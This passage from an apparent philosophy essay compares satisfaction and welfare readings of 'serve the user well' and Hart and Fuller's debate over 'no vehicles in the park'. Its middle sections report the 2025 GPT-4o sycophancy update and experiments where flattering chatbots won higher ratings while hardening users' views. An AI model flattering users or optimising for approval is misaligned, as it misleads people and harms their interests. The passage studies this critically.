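Philosophers often call the desire theory the "desire-satisfaction" theory, which is confusing here because "satisfaction" can also mean a feeling. In this theory, a desire is satisfied when what the person wanted happens, whether or not they feel anything. Suppose a user asks Tom to find a home for her old dog, then moves abroad and never hears that he found one. Her desire is satisfied, though she never feels satisfied. If another user wants a good cover letter and believes Tom when he says his bad one is excellent, she feels satisfied without getting what she wanted.

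Even so, on a desire theory, pleasing people and serving their welfare often coincide. Most people want a help desk to be pleasant, so a pleasant reply gives them one thing they want. They are also usually pleased to get the other things they want, if they can tell whether they have got them. A man with a frozen screen will know within a minute whether Tom's advice worked, so his satisfaction is a good guide to whether he got what he wanted.

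User satisfaction is a poor guide when the user can't check the answer. If Nadia wants above all to hear that she was right, then telling her so may well serve her welfare on the actual-desire theory. But people who ask whether they were right usually want to know, or want to have been right, and Tom can't make her right by telling her that she was. Flattery is even less useful on the informed-desire theory, because few people would want a compliment they knew was false.

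Satisfaction and welfare also overlap to some extent on the other theories. Being pleased with a help desk is a small pleasure, so hedonists count it as part of welfare, and most objective lists include enjoyment. On nearly every theory, pleasing Nadia counts in a reply's favour, and the two readings lead to different replies only when something else matters more.

### Whether goodness is a magnet

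There is one serious argument that naturalness favours welfare after all. To call something good for Nadia is arguably to say that there is a reason to want it for her sake, which would make welfare a normative property, like rightness. If normative properties mark real divisions in nature, as charge does, they may attract reference more strongly than a state of mind like satisfaction does.

The usual reason for believing in normative magnets comes from a thought experiment that Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published in the early 1990s. They were arguing against Richard Boyd's theory that a moral word refers to whatever natural property causally regulates people's use of it. They imagined Moral Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours. Suppose that our use of "wrong" responds to whether acts have bad consequences, while the use of "wrong" on Twin Earth responds to whether acts break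 certain duties. On Boyd's theory, as Horgan and Timmons understand it, the two words then refer to different properties. If a woman from Earth says that a kind lie isn't wrong and a man from Twin Earth says that it is, the theory implies that both may be correct and that they aren't disagreeing, yet they seem to be. By contrast, if the liquid in Twin Earth's rivers turns out to be some other chemical, we simply say that people there use "water" for something else.

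Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson explain the disagreement by magnetism in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem* (2016). If one moral property is much more natural than its neighbours, both communities can refer to it even though they use their words differently, and the woman and the man disagree about whether the lie has it. This requires at least intermediate magnetism, because each community's use fits a different property. The property must also be very natural, and Lewis's measure gives no reason to expect that. A definition of wrongness in terms of mass and charge would presumably be as long as definitions of most other things people care about. Someone who believes in moral magnets therefore needs another account of naturalness, perhaps one on which a property can rank highly because of what it explains in ethics.

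There are also ways to deal with Moral Twin Earth without magnetism. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, agrees that "wrong" refers to the same thing in both communities, but he derives this from a general theory of interpretation and assumptions about what is in fact right and wrong. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Boyd never had the problem, because Boyd's theory includes an epistemic condition on reference as well as a causal one. Others think people can disagree even when they mean different things by a word. If any of these replies works, the example is much weaker evidence for moral magnets.

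Even if Dunaway and McPherson are right about "wrong", their conclusion doesn't transfer easily to "serve the user well". Peter Geach pointed out in the 1950s that "good" usually works like "big" rather than "red". A big mouse is big for a mouse, and a good burglar is good as a burglar, not necessarily as a person. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* applies this idea to Horgan and Timmons's example, treating "good" as a word whose standard comes from the role or kind in question. "Well" seems to behave the same way. Waiters serve people well mostly by pleasing them, and doctors mostly by doing them good. If roles set the standard, the staff need to know whether a help desk is more like a restaurant or a surgery, and naturalness doesn't settle that.

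We can also run the thought experiment on "serve well". Suppose managers on Earth say "served her well" when a user is pleased, and managers on Twin Earth say it when a user is better off. The Earth manager says Tom served Nadia well, and the Twin Earth manager says he didn't. Once each explains how they use the words, most people would probably say the managers have been talking past each other. The managers may still disagree about how a help desk ought to treat people, but that disagreement is about "ought". So the intuition that supports a magnet for "wrong" seems to be missing for "serve well".

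Rightness is also a different property from user welfare. If Ben asks for help hiding his income from the tax office, the reply that leaves him best off may not be the right one. A magnet for rightness would therefore make "Serve the user well" mean "Do what is right", which is neither of the readings in dispute.

The argument is strongest if the magnet is the property of being good *for* a person. That property would favour the welfare reading directly, and even weak magnetism would be enough, since we are supposing that satisfaction and welfare fit use equally well. Someone who accepts all this should conclude that the constraint settles the owner's instruction, and that Tom should suggest the phone call. But she has to believe that being good for someone is a highly natural property, and Moral Twin Earth is not direct evidence for that, because it is about moral wrongness. She would also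 have to admit that Tom may not know which column in the table the property corresponds to, so he could be sure that the instruction means welfare and still be unable to answer Ana.

In any case, the magnet might not settle what Tom should do. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a reply to a book by Timothy Williamson, describes a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows both what is right and what is "right" in the local sense. She still has to decide which of the two to act on, and a theory of what the words refer to won't settle that. Similarly, Tom could learn that "well" refers to welfare and still have to decide whether to do what the owner ordered.

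### A hundred letters

Suppose the desk receives a hundred letters. For 95 of them, the reply that would please the user most is also the best for her, but for the other five, including Nadia's, it isn't. In a trial, Tom and his colleague Ruth each answer all hundred, Tom following the satisfaction reading and Ruth the welfare reading. Users rate every reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Tom and Ruth send the same replies on the 95, so they get the same ratings. Suppose users approve of 90 of those replies. On the other five, users approve of all of Tom's replies and one of Ruth's.

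| | Approvals on the 95 | Approvals on the 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom (satisfaction) | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Ruth (welfare) | 90 | 1 | 91 |

If the owner sees only the 95, she can't tell which reading either of them is following. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that Tom follows satisfaction or welfare, and let *p* be the probability of getting these ratings. It is the same on both hypotheses, because the replies are the same. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that he follows satisfaction is now

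0.5*p* / (0.5*p* + 0.5*p*) = 0.5,

which is where she started. Another 95,000 letters of the same kind would leave her there too. A high score tells her that Tom is good at something, but not whether it is pleasing people or helping them.

Spot checks may not help either. If she reads ten of the hundred letters, chosen at random, there is a 58% chance that she will see none of the five. If she looks at the totals, she may conclude from Ruth's score, which is four points lower, that Ruth is slightly worse at the job. That is true only on the satisfaction reading. Thumbs measure satisfaction, so using them to choose between Tom and Ruth assumes that reading of "well". If she then trains new staff to copy whoever gets the most thumbs, they will all learn to answer Nadia as Tom does.

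### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI did something similar with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). During reinforcement learning, a stage of training, various reward signals score the model's responses, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

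Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process did not test for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery. Some of its expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and completed the release on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and said that releasing it was "the wrong call".

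The episode shows that a model can get good ratings before release and still behave in ways that are bad for users. It doesn't show that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback alone caused the problem. OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The episode also isn't a clear case of users who were pleased but worse off, since OpenAI admits in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that sycophantic interactions can be unsettling and distressing. A user may like each compliment but be sick of them within days.

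In that first account, the problem is too much attention to "short-term feedback", and the promised remedy is to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". This is an improvement, but even long-term satisfaction can differ from welfare. Nadia could remain delighted with Tom's reply for thirty years and still be worse off because she never speaks to her sister in that time.

### Experiments on flattering chatbots

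Nadia's letter closely resembles an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They randomly assigned some people a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified, and the others one instructed to treat them as unjustified. Afterwards, the first group rated themselves about one point further "in the right" than the second on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

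They also preferred the chatbot that took their side. In an earlier version under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that these participants rated its replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger, and about the same whether the reply was warm or machine-like.

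These are good candidates for separating cases, with two reservations. The rival chatbot in the live experiment was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it was not a balanced adviser. Part of the gap may come from people who disliked being told off, or who apologised for things that weren't their fault. The experiment also measured what people intended to do just after the conversation, not how their lives went. Losing a sister over a seating plan is bad for Nadia on most theories of welfare, but ending a quarrel is not better for people in every case.

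Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model. One was instructed to put accuracy first, two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. In a test where a simulated user kept insisting on wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up right on 81.9% of questions, the version without special instructions on 59.6%, and the most sycophantic on 8.7%. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Their average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the one without special instructions.

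People liked the more accurate chatbot less, but it is not clear that it helped them more. In a second study, 198 other people drafted emails, including a complaint about the wrong pair of headphones, and revised them using a chatbot's comments. The final emails were about equally good whichever version of the chatbot they used. Perhaps the task was too easy for honest criticism to matter. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so people may have disliked the tone rather than the disagreement.

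In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 people worked on machine-learning problems with two chatbots, one less sycophantic than the other. One participant believed that a model couldn't be overfitting (learning quirks of its data that won't recur) because it used only six features. The less sycophantic chatbot disagreed, but the participant kept the belief and rated the chatbot as unreliable because of the correction. On the satisfaction reading, the chatbot served this person badly, even though it had corrected a mistake. Still, participants on the whole rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and for helping them improve, so candour does not always lower approval.

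The strongest evidence on the other side is in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision problems, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each person stated an initial leaning, and some then chatted with an AI before deciding. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings, and the gap between those with opposite leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. They also did slightly better on problems with a correct answer. Most of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

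They also tested a version with instructions to be more sycophantic, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. Satisfaction and, as far as anybody can tell, welfare both favour less flattery here. This is compatible with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a chatbot that takes the user's side with one that opposes it, whereas this experiment compared some flattery with more flattery or with no chatbot. The subjects also differ. A chatbot can flatter an investor and still tell him something useful about shares, but it may have less to tell Nadia once it has agreed that her sister was unreasonable. The figure of five letters in a hundred was invented, and these experiments suggest that the true number depends heavily on what people write in about.

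### What developers tell their chatbots

Developers give their chatbots longer instructions than the owner's. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave, tell the models to help users without flattering them or always agreeing with them. In explaining the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also writes about aligning its models' values with "people's welfare", which goes further than long-term satisfaction.

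Anthropic published a similar document, a constitution for its Claude models, in January 2026. Under it, Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Users' reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection.

Both companies have therefore rejected the idea that serving a user well means only winning their immediate approval. They did so by adding words to the instruction, which works whether or not welfare is more natural than satisfaction. Neither has chosen a single theory of welfare. "Flourishing" suggests an objective list theory, while "endorse on reflection" suggests an informed desire theory. If Ana asked for her father's file, the best reply would differ between the two theories.

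## The letter of a rule or its purpose

"Serve well" might mean satisfaction or welfare. But people can agree about what every word of an instruction means and still disagree about what it requires. Suppose a sign at a park gate reads "No vehicles in the park", and some veterans want to put an old army truck inside as a war memorial. Joan, the park keeper, knows that the truck is a vehicle and that it will never run anybody over. She has to turn it away if she goes by the letter of the rule, but she can let it in if she goes by the purpose.

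The *literal scope* of an instruction is the range of cases its words cover in their ordinary meaning. Its *purposive scope* is the range of cases its aim covers. Textualists think a rule applies to its literal scope, at least when the words are clear. Purposivists think the rule's aim can narrow or widen that scope.

### Hart's rule and Fuller's truck

H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, made the rule famous in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). He thought the American legal realists had spent so long on hard appeal cases that they exaggerated how often legal rules leave the answer open. Hart replied that general words must have some standard instances, or we couldn't use them to tell one another what to do. "Vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which includes ordinary cars, and a penumbra of debatable cases, such as bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and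 aeroplanes. A judge has to think about what the rule ought to cover when a case falls in the penumbra, but in core cases she can say what the law is without first deciding what it ought to be.

The truck comes from a reply by Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) argued that even Hart's core depends on the rule's purpose. An ordinary car is both noisy and dangerous, so it must stay out whether the rule is meant to keep the park quiet or to keep people safe. We reach that answer too quickly to notice that we have thought about the purpose, but we do notice when we consider the truck, which Fuller imagines "in perfect working order".

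Schauer (2008) points out in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that the truck isn't an ideal example. Somebody might say that a truck bolted to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, so the letter of the rule doesn't exclude it and there is no conflict between letter and purpose. (Schauer thinks Fuller narrowly wins this argument, because we call a broken-down car a "disabled vehicle".) Fuller's other example is better. A law makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station, with a fine of five dollars, and the police bring two men before a judge. One was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright and snoring gently. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrested him before he fell asleep. By the letter of the law, only the passenger committed the offence. Fuller asks whether the judge would be unfaithful to the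 law if she fined the man with the pillow and let the passenger go.

### Running the test on the sign

Joan could try the four-step test on her sign. Suppose for now that the council's only aim was safety, and that she begins with two readings:

- On the *literal* reading, a thing may not enter the park if it is a vehicle.
- On the *safety* reading, a thing may not enter the park if it would make the people there less safe on the whole.

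Later writers added an ambulance to Fuller's truck, and a crossbow will be useful too.

| Case | Literal reading | Safety reading |
|---|---|---|
| A family car taking a short cut | Forbids | Forbids |
| The memorial truck | Forbids | Allows |
| An ambulance fetching a man with a heart attack | Forbids | Allows |
| A crossbow, for target practice by the pond | Allows | Forbids |
| A kite | Allows | Allows |

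Which of these readings looks gerrymandered depends on where we start. If "vehicle" is one of our basic words, and we have a name for each awkward case, then the things that the safety reading forbids are

(vehicles and not ambulances and not memorials) or crossbows.

That has five connectives, and it looks like the work of somebody with friends in the ambulance service. But suppose our basic word is "dangerous", meaning that a thing makes people in the park less safe on the whole. The literal reading then forbids

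(dangerous things and not crossbows) or ambulances or memorials.

That has four connectives, and now the literal reading has the arbitrary list. A council that wanted to protect people would hardly ban dangerous things, ambulances and one stationary truck.

| Basic words (toy costs) | Literal reading | Safety reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Vehicle" and names for the odd cases | 0 | 5 |
| "Dangerous" and names for the odd cases | 4 | 0 |

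As with satisfaction and welfare, which of the two readings ranks as more natural depends on the vocabulary, and neither vocabulary is contrived. Vehicles really are alike in some ways, and so are things that injure people.

It is also not obvious which word is closer to the fundamental properties. A definition of "dangerous" would have to mention people, injuries and probabilities. A definition of "vehicle" by visible features seems simpler, but it soon gives wrong results. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes, describes hypothetical judges who notice that every vehicle in the earlier cases went on land, had four wheels and could carry a person. If they take those features as the test, Joan must turn away wheelchairs and let helicopters land. We could instead define a vehicle as something people make to carry people or goods, but that definition refers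 to its makers' intentions, so it is no longer clearly simpler than a definition of "dangerous".

The safety reading breaks this apparent tie because it fits use badly. Nobody consults a sign about vehicles to find out whether she may bring a crossbow. Purposivists can offer Joan a narrower reading, on which a *vehicle* may not enter if it would make people less safe. This keeps out the car, lets in the truck and the ambulance, and doesn't cover crossbows. But "dangerous vehicle" is "vehicle" with a condition added, so its definition is longer. If the two readings fit use equally well, the constraint favours the plain one, and Hart seems to have won the dispute.

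### The words and the rule

Hart hasn't won, because Fuller doesn't need "vehicle" to mean *dangerous vehicle*. Schauer thinks Fuller harmed his own case by suggesting that the truck might not be a vehicle for the purposes of this rule. The example is striking because the truck plainly is a vehicle. If Fuller had asked whether the rule forbids a memorial bed of poppies, Schauer says, "we would have thought him daft". So Fuller should agree that "vehicle" means vehicle, and that the constraint gives the correct reading of the word. He can still ask whether the council made a rule that keeps out the truck when it put up those words.

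Lewis's constraint doesn't answer that question. It helps to assign meanings to the words of a whole language, and "vehicle" has the same meaning on Joan's sign as in an advertisement for car insurance. The constraint doesn't determine what a council does by using the word on a particular occasion. With "Bring the light coat", the open question was which sense of "light" the speaker was using, but the dispute about the truck remains even though everybody knows which sense of "vehicle" the council was using.

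People can agree about what a law's words mean and still disagree about how to decide a case. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), Elmer Palmer had murdered his grandfather, who had named him in his will. Schauer explains that New York's law on wills made exceptions for fraud, duress and incapacity, but not for murder. The majority and the dissenting judge both accepted that the words, taken literally, gave Elmer the property, but only the dissenting judge would have let him have it. A complete ranking of the candidate meanings of "will" and "property" would not have settled their disagreement.

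One might object that purpose affects what the words themselves mean on a given occasion. Fuller suggests this when he asks whether the judge may take "sleep" to mean something like spreading oneself out on a bench for the night, "or as if to spend the night". Some experimental evidence also supports the objection, since learning a rule's purpose changes people's beliefs about what a word like "vehicle" covers in that rule. If so, *vehicle*, *dangerous vehicle* and *noisy vehicle* may all be candidate meanings for the word on Joan's sign, and we can use the constraint to compare them after all.

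Schauer warns against taking this too far, because if a word had only the meaning it acquires on each occasion, we couldn't understand a sentence we had never heard before. He doesn't deny that a smaller community can have its own meaning for a word. In baseball, the American and National Leagues used to call strikes differently under the same rule book, but an umpire in one league couldn't call strikes the other league's way whenever he liked.

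Even if words change their meaning with the purpose of a rule, naturalness does little to help us choose between meanings. It would favour *vehicle* over *dangerous vehicle*, and *sleep* over Fuller's substitute, which contains an "or". The longer meanings can be preferred only if they fit use better, and they fit better only because we have already counted the rule's purpose as part of use, so the purpose would be deciding the case.

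### Ranking whole rules

Perhaps the constraint should apply to whole rules as well as to words. By putting up its sign, the council would then have made the most natural rule that fits what it said and did. Lewis doesn't propose this, but someone who likes his theory could add it.

The proposal excludes rules with arbitrary dates and exceptions, just as the constraint does for words. It is much less useful for the truck, even if we say that the more natural rule is the one that has Joan going on in the same way as before. For ten years, she has turned away cars, vans and motorcycles. She would be going on in the same way if she turned away the truck, because she has always turned away vehicles, but also if she let it in, because she has only ever turned away things that might hurt somebody.

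We could instead measure rules by length, as we did with properties. The results are definite but strange. As we saw with the cactus, length counts against every exception, even a sensible one, so "no vehicles" ranks above "no vehicles, except those that do no harm". Schauer mentions an example from Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century jurist, in which a surgeon performs an emergency operation in a town that forbids drawing blood in the streets. The rule is shorter without an exception for surgeons, so by this measure the surgeon has broken it.

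Length doesn't always favour the letter, though. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a law required people to file certain papers "prior to December 31". The Supreme Court enforced the letter, so somebody who filed on 31 December was a day late, despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include the last day of the year. "Within the year" is a simpler condition than "within the year, but not on its last day", so here the more natural rule is the one Congress presumably had in mind. Whether or not the Court was right, the length of a rule's definition doesn't seem to decide either this case or the surgeon's. People excuse the surgeon because he was saving a life, while those who defend *Locke* say that a deadline has to fall somewhere and is useless if it moves.

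A defender of the proposal can reply that fit comes before naturalness. The lawmakers would never have complained about the surgeon, so a rule with an exception for him fits better. And in *Locke*, Congress wrote "prior to", just as Lewis's teasing philosopher explicitly tells himself that he will take up quadding. But for the surgeon, the defender relies on what the lawmakers would have said if someone had asked them, and for the deadline she relies on what they wrote. Purposivists think that what lawmakers would have said should count for more, and textualists think that what they wrote should. We don't know which rule fits best until we settle that dispute, and ranking the rules by naturalness can't settle it.

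### Which purpose?

If Joan decides to go by the rule's purpose, she still has to work out what it is. Fuller mentions quiet and safety, and doesn't choose between them, because an ordinary car threatens both. PLEA's *no vehicles in the park*, a lesson plan for schools, suggests that a park preserves an element of nature and gives people a place for recreation, and that the rule lets them play or relax without worrying about traffic. Safety and quiet might both serve that wider aim, which we can call enjoyment.

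| Vehicle | Safety | Quiet | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A noisy petrol car at speed | Keep out | Keep out | Keep out |
| A silent electric car at speed | Keep out | Let in | Keep out |
| An ice-cream van playing its tune | Let in | Keep out | Let in |
| An ambulance with its siren on | Let in | Keep out | Let in |
| The memorial truck | Let in | Let in | Depends whom you ask |

The ambulance is in some ways a harder case than the truck. If quiet were the only aim, Joan would have to ask the crew to switch off the siren or wait outside. Nobody believes the council wanted this. We let the ambulance in because of a further aim, such as saving lives, which the council certainly had but may never have connected with the sign.

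The last entry in the table matters because Fuller imagined other citizens who thought the truck an eyesore and cited the vehicle rule to keep it out. If the rule has the widest of the three aims, Joan has to decide whether an army truck improves a park, which is the question the town was already arguing about.

Some aims are even wider than enjoyment. Schauer explains that Fuller believed particular rules had purposes and that law as a whole had one too, which was to regulate human conduct reasonably. Hart later conceded that a legal system could use a rule's purpose instead of its wording to separate clear cases from doubtful ones. But Schauer thinks that Hart meant only the purpose of the particular rule, and that Hart would have objected if a judge had set aside both a rule's wording and its purpose because she thought justice or good policy required something else.

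Joan can't use naturalness to decide how broad a purpose to attribute to a rule. The widest candidate tends to be the easiest to define, as with the beagle in the hotel. "Whatever is best" is about as short as a purpose can be, but if she attributed it to every rule, then "No vehicles", "Keep off the grass" and "Dogs must be on a lead" would all be the same rule. The narrowest purpose is no better, because if the aim was to keep out exactly the things that are vehicles, the purpose never differs from the letter.

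It is also somewhat unclear whose purpose counts. Schauer distinguishes the aim a reasonable person would see in a rule from the aim its writers had in mind. If Joan learned from the minutes that the council passed the rule after a councillor tripped over a tricycle, it would still be odd to conclude that the rule allows lorries.

Sometimes there may be no fact about what a rule's purpose requires. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gives the example of an electric toy car in a park that bans vehicles. The lawmakers had decided that they preferred peace in the park to ordinary motor cars, but they had never considered whether they preferred it to a child's pleasure in driving a toy one. Hart thinks their aim is indeterminate on that question until somebody considers it. A judge who turns to the purpose because two readings of the wording are tied may therefore find two aims tied as well.

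*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) applies Hart's point to artificial intelligence. A judge extends the pattern of earlier decisions to a new case, and a language model extends patterns in its training data to a new request. Several extensions may fit the past equally well. A judge can then consult justice, policy or principle, and developers try to train their models to consult principles such as helpfulness and fairness. This is an argument by analogy, not evidence about how models read rules. But if the analogy holds, a developer who tells a model to follow the purpose of its instructions has the same trouble as Joan, because the developer may not have decided how much of one aim to give up for another.

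### The case for the letter

The best argument for textualism is that people can know in advance what a rule requires of them. Schauer points to the driver of a pickup truck who arrives with his family and a picnic, sees the sign and turns round. He doesn't need to have a theory of what parks are for, or to guess Joan's. This predictability matters most when people disagree about what is good. A cyclist, a birdwatcher and a father of four may never agree about the proper use of a park, but they can all tell that a van is a vehicle.

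Textualists add that the people who apply rules make mistakes. Suppose a hundred vehicles arrive in a year, and that turning them all away would be wrong in four cases, perhaps two ambulances, a wheelchair and the truck. If Joan always follows the letter, she makes four mistakes. If she considers the purpose each time and misjudges one case in ten, she makes ten. She would do better with the purpose only if she could get her rate of error below 4%. Schauer defends the letter on similar grounds, saying that we sometimes have to live with a bad result as the price of not letting judges, officials and police officers rewrite rules whenever they think, perhaps wrongly, that they can improve them. (The sum assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. One ambulance might outweigh any number of vans.)

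Lawmakers can agree on a rule without agreeing on its purpose. Suppose four of the council's nine members want a safer park, four want a quieter one, and one has neither aim. All nine vote for "No vehicles in the park". Neither safety nor quiet has a majority, and the council as a whole adopted only the sentence. A purposivist who enforces "the council's aim" may therefore be enforcing an aim that most members didn't share.

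American courts sometimes follow the letter at great expense. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court applied the plain words of the Endangered Species Act to protect the habitat of the snail darter, a three-inch fish. The majority admitted that this would sacrifice great public benefits and millions of dollars. Congress amended the law the same year, and textualists can say that this is how it ought to work, with judges applying the rule and Congress using its authority to change it.

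Textualism needs an account of what a law's words tell people. Tobia and Slocum (2022) report in *The Interpretation of Law* that courts increasingly presume that a law means what it communicates to an ordinary reader. Textualists therefore accept rules of thumb about language and distrust those that reflect values, such as reading an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. But Tobia and Slocum, who ran a study with 1,520 ordinary people, argue that some of the value-based rules are also part of how we understand a text. If ordinary readers assume that a ban on vehicles doesn't apply to ambulances, then a textualist who cares about ordinary readers should let the ambulance in. The council couldn't solve this by adding "Read this sign literally", because Joan would then have to interpret that sentence too.

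### The case for the purpose

The best argument for purposivism is that it is faithful to the lawmaker. People make rules to achieve something, and they write them in general terms without foreseeing every case. *United States v. Kirby* (1868) concerned a law that made it a crime to wilfully obstruct the mail or its carriers. An officer had arrested a mail carrier, which obstructed him, but the Supreme Court held that the law didn't apply. If members of Congress had been asked whether they meant to protect mail carriers from arrest, they would surely have said no, and it seems perverse to obey them by doing what they would have told us not to do.

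Purposivists can also claim some of the benefits of predictability. Everybody, including the ambulance crew and the council, expects Joan to open the gate for an ambulance. Following the letter of a rule is predictable only when people expect it, and in some cases they don't.

Fuller's bolder claim, that we can never apply a rule without some idea of its purpose, is harder to accept. Suppose a sign on a bridge reads "No yellow umbrellas". A walker with an open yellow umbrella may have no idea why anyone would object to it, but she still knows that the sign applies to her. Fuller could reply that she won't know what to do if the umbrella is folded in her bag. That is true, but it shows only that purposes help in doubtful cases, which Hart never denied, and not that she needs to know the purpose when her umbrella is open.

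A purposivist doesn't always have to choose between purposes. Fuller observed that we can exclude an ordinary car without deciding between quiet and safety, and the same goes for letting in the truck. Even if four councillors wanted safety and four wanted quiet, excluding the car serves both aims, and a truck on a pedestal threatens neither. But a purposivist has to say more about the electric car and the ice-cream van, where the two aims conflict.

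How much weight to give the letter may depend on the institution. Schauer thinks that each side described a real part of the law and neglected another. American judges set aside clear words more readily than British judges do, but even in the United States, courts in many cases less famous than *Riggs* have allowed people who bore some responsibility for a death to inherit. Schauer reads the later Hart as saying that a legal system may consult purposes but needn't. If so, two towns could put up identical park signs and have different rules, because only one town's park keepers have always gone by the letter. A complete ranking of properties by naturalness would be the same in both towns.

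### How people judge the conflict

Hart and Fuller seem to make different predictions about what people will say when letter and purpose conflict, which can happen in two ways. Suppose a house has a "no shoes" rule to keep the floor clean. Wearing brand-new shoes inside breaks the letter of the rule but does nothing against its purpose, which makes it a case of *overinclusion*. Walking in with muddy bare feet defeats the purpose without breaking the letter, which makes it a case of *underinclusion*. González-García and Ruz likewise treat letter and purpose as two independent standards for what counts as breaking a rule. If people go by the letter, they should say that the new shoes break the rule and the muddy feet don't, and if they go by the purpose, they should say the opposite.

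Researchers tested this in a series of experiments with volunteers recruited largely through social media. In one, 272 people read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after a customer's dog had run about, jumped and barked. They knew the owner wanted to spare other customers a nuisance. Each person then judged four of eight incidents. Nearly everybody (97%) said that a badly behaved dog broke the rule, and dressing it as a pig made hardly any difference (96%). Only 7% said that a goldfish did. But people split almost evenly over a guide dog, with 48% saying that it broke the rule. Overall, they were more likely to say that the rule was broken by a well-behaved dog than by a troublesome animal or object that wasn't a dog.

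In another experiment, 200 people, about half of them with some legal training, judged cases under four rules, including Hart's rule about vehicles and Fuller's about sleeping in the station. The researchers varied whether each act broke the rule's letter, its purpose, both or neither. The estimated probability that a participant would call an act a violation was 62% when it broke only the letter and 22% when it broke only the purpose. People with legal training showed the same pattern. The results favour Hart, though both letter and purpose had an effect.

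A later experiment complicates the result. The earlier participants had answered questions about the rule's letter and purpose while deciding whether somebody had broken it. The researchers suspected that this had changed the answers, so they gave 364 new people clear cases of one kind or the other and varied the accompanying questions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person had broken the rule.

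| Question alongside | Overinclusion | Underinclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None about blame | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| Whether the person was morally to blame | 4.58 | 3.45 |

The preference for the letter of the rule disappeared when people weren't asked about blame. A plausible explanation is that people who have already said whether they blame someone assume the question about the rule is about something else, so they go by the rule's wording. People who have no other way to express disapproval may do so by saying that the person broke the rule.

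Another experiment, with 175 people and 24 borderline cases, also separated the questions. In one case, a law passed after a fatal accident forbids sending text messages while driving, and a driver dictates a message to his phone and then causes a serious crash. Some participants judged only whether the act fitted the words of the rule, others only whether the person was to blame, and others only whether he had broken the rule. Across the 24 cases, average answers about rule-breaking had a correlation of 0.55 with answers about the words and 0.61 with answers about blame, where 1 would be a perfect match. So in doubtful cases, neither standard was clearly stronger.

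These results are evidence about fit with use, and they give Joan no reason to think that either reading of a rule fits ordinary judgement well enough to eliminate the other. They also suggest that her phrasing of the question could influence the answer, much as Williams's two ways of telling the story about torture lead to different judgements about who will suffer.

The preference for the letter also varies markedly between countries. Hannikainen (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, describes studies with 5,794 participants, including a survey experiment in 15 countries. People generally relied more on a rule's letter than on its spirit, but the strength of this tendency varied because moral judgements affected people's answers more in some countries than in others. Legal experts were more textualist than laypeople because they were more inclined to disregard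 their moral judgements.

The research also suggests why people favour the letter. In a two-player game, participants kept more closely to the literal meaning when they had an incentive to give the same answer as a partner they could not talk to. If two strangers have to agree on whether a guide dog breaks the rule, each may be unsure how the other feels about guide dogs, but both know that it is a dog. The literal meaning is what game theorists call a focal point, an answer that each player can expect the other to pick.

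A related experiment with 176 people makes it less likely that the letter of a rule is a focal point because words like "dog" stand for natural kinds. Participants judged cases such as a driver who had used alcohol-based mouthwash under a zero-tolerance alcohol policy, and a driver who had taken ecstasy, which the policy didn't mention. When people played again with a partner they had already coordinated with by following the letter, they were more likely to say that the mouthwash broke the rule and the ecstasy didn't. What they had learned about this partner affected their answers, although alcohol was as natural a category as before.

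### Loopholes

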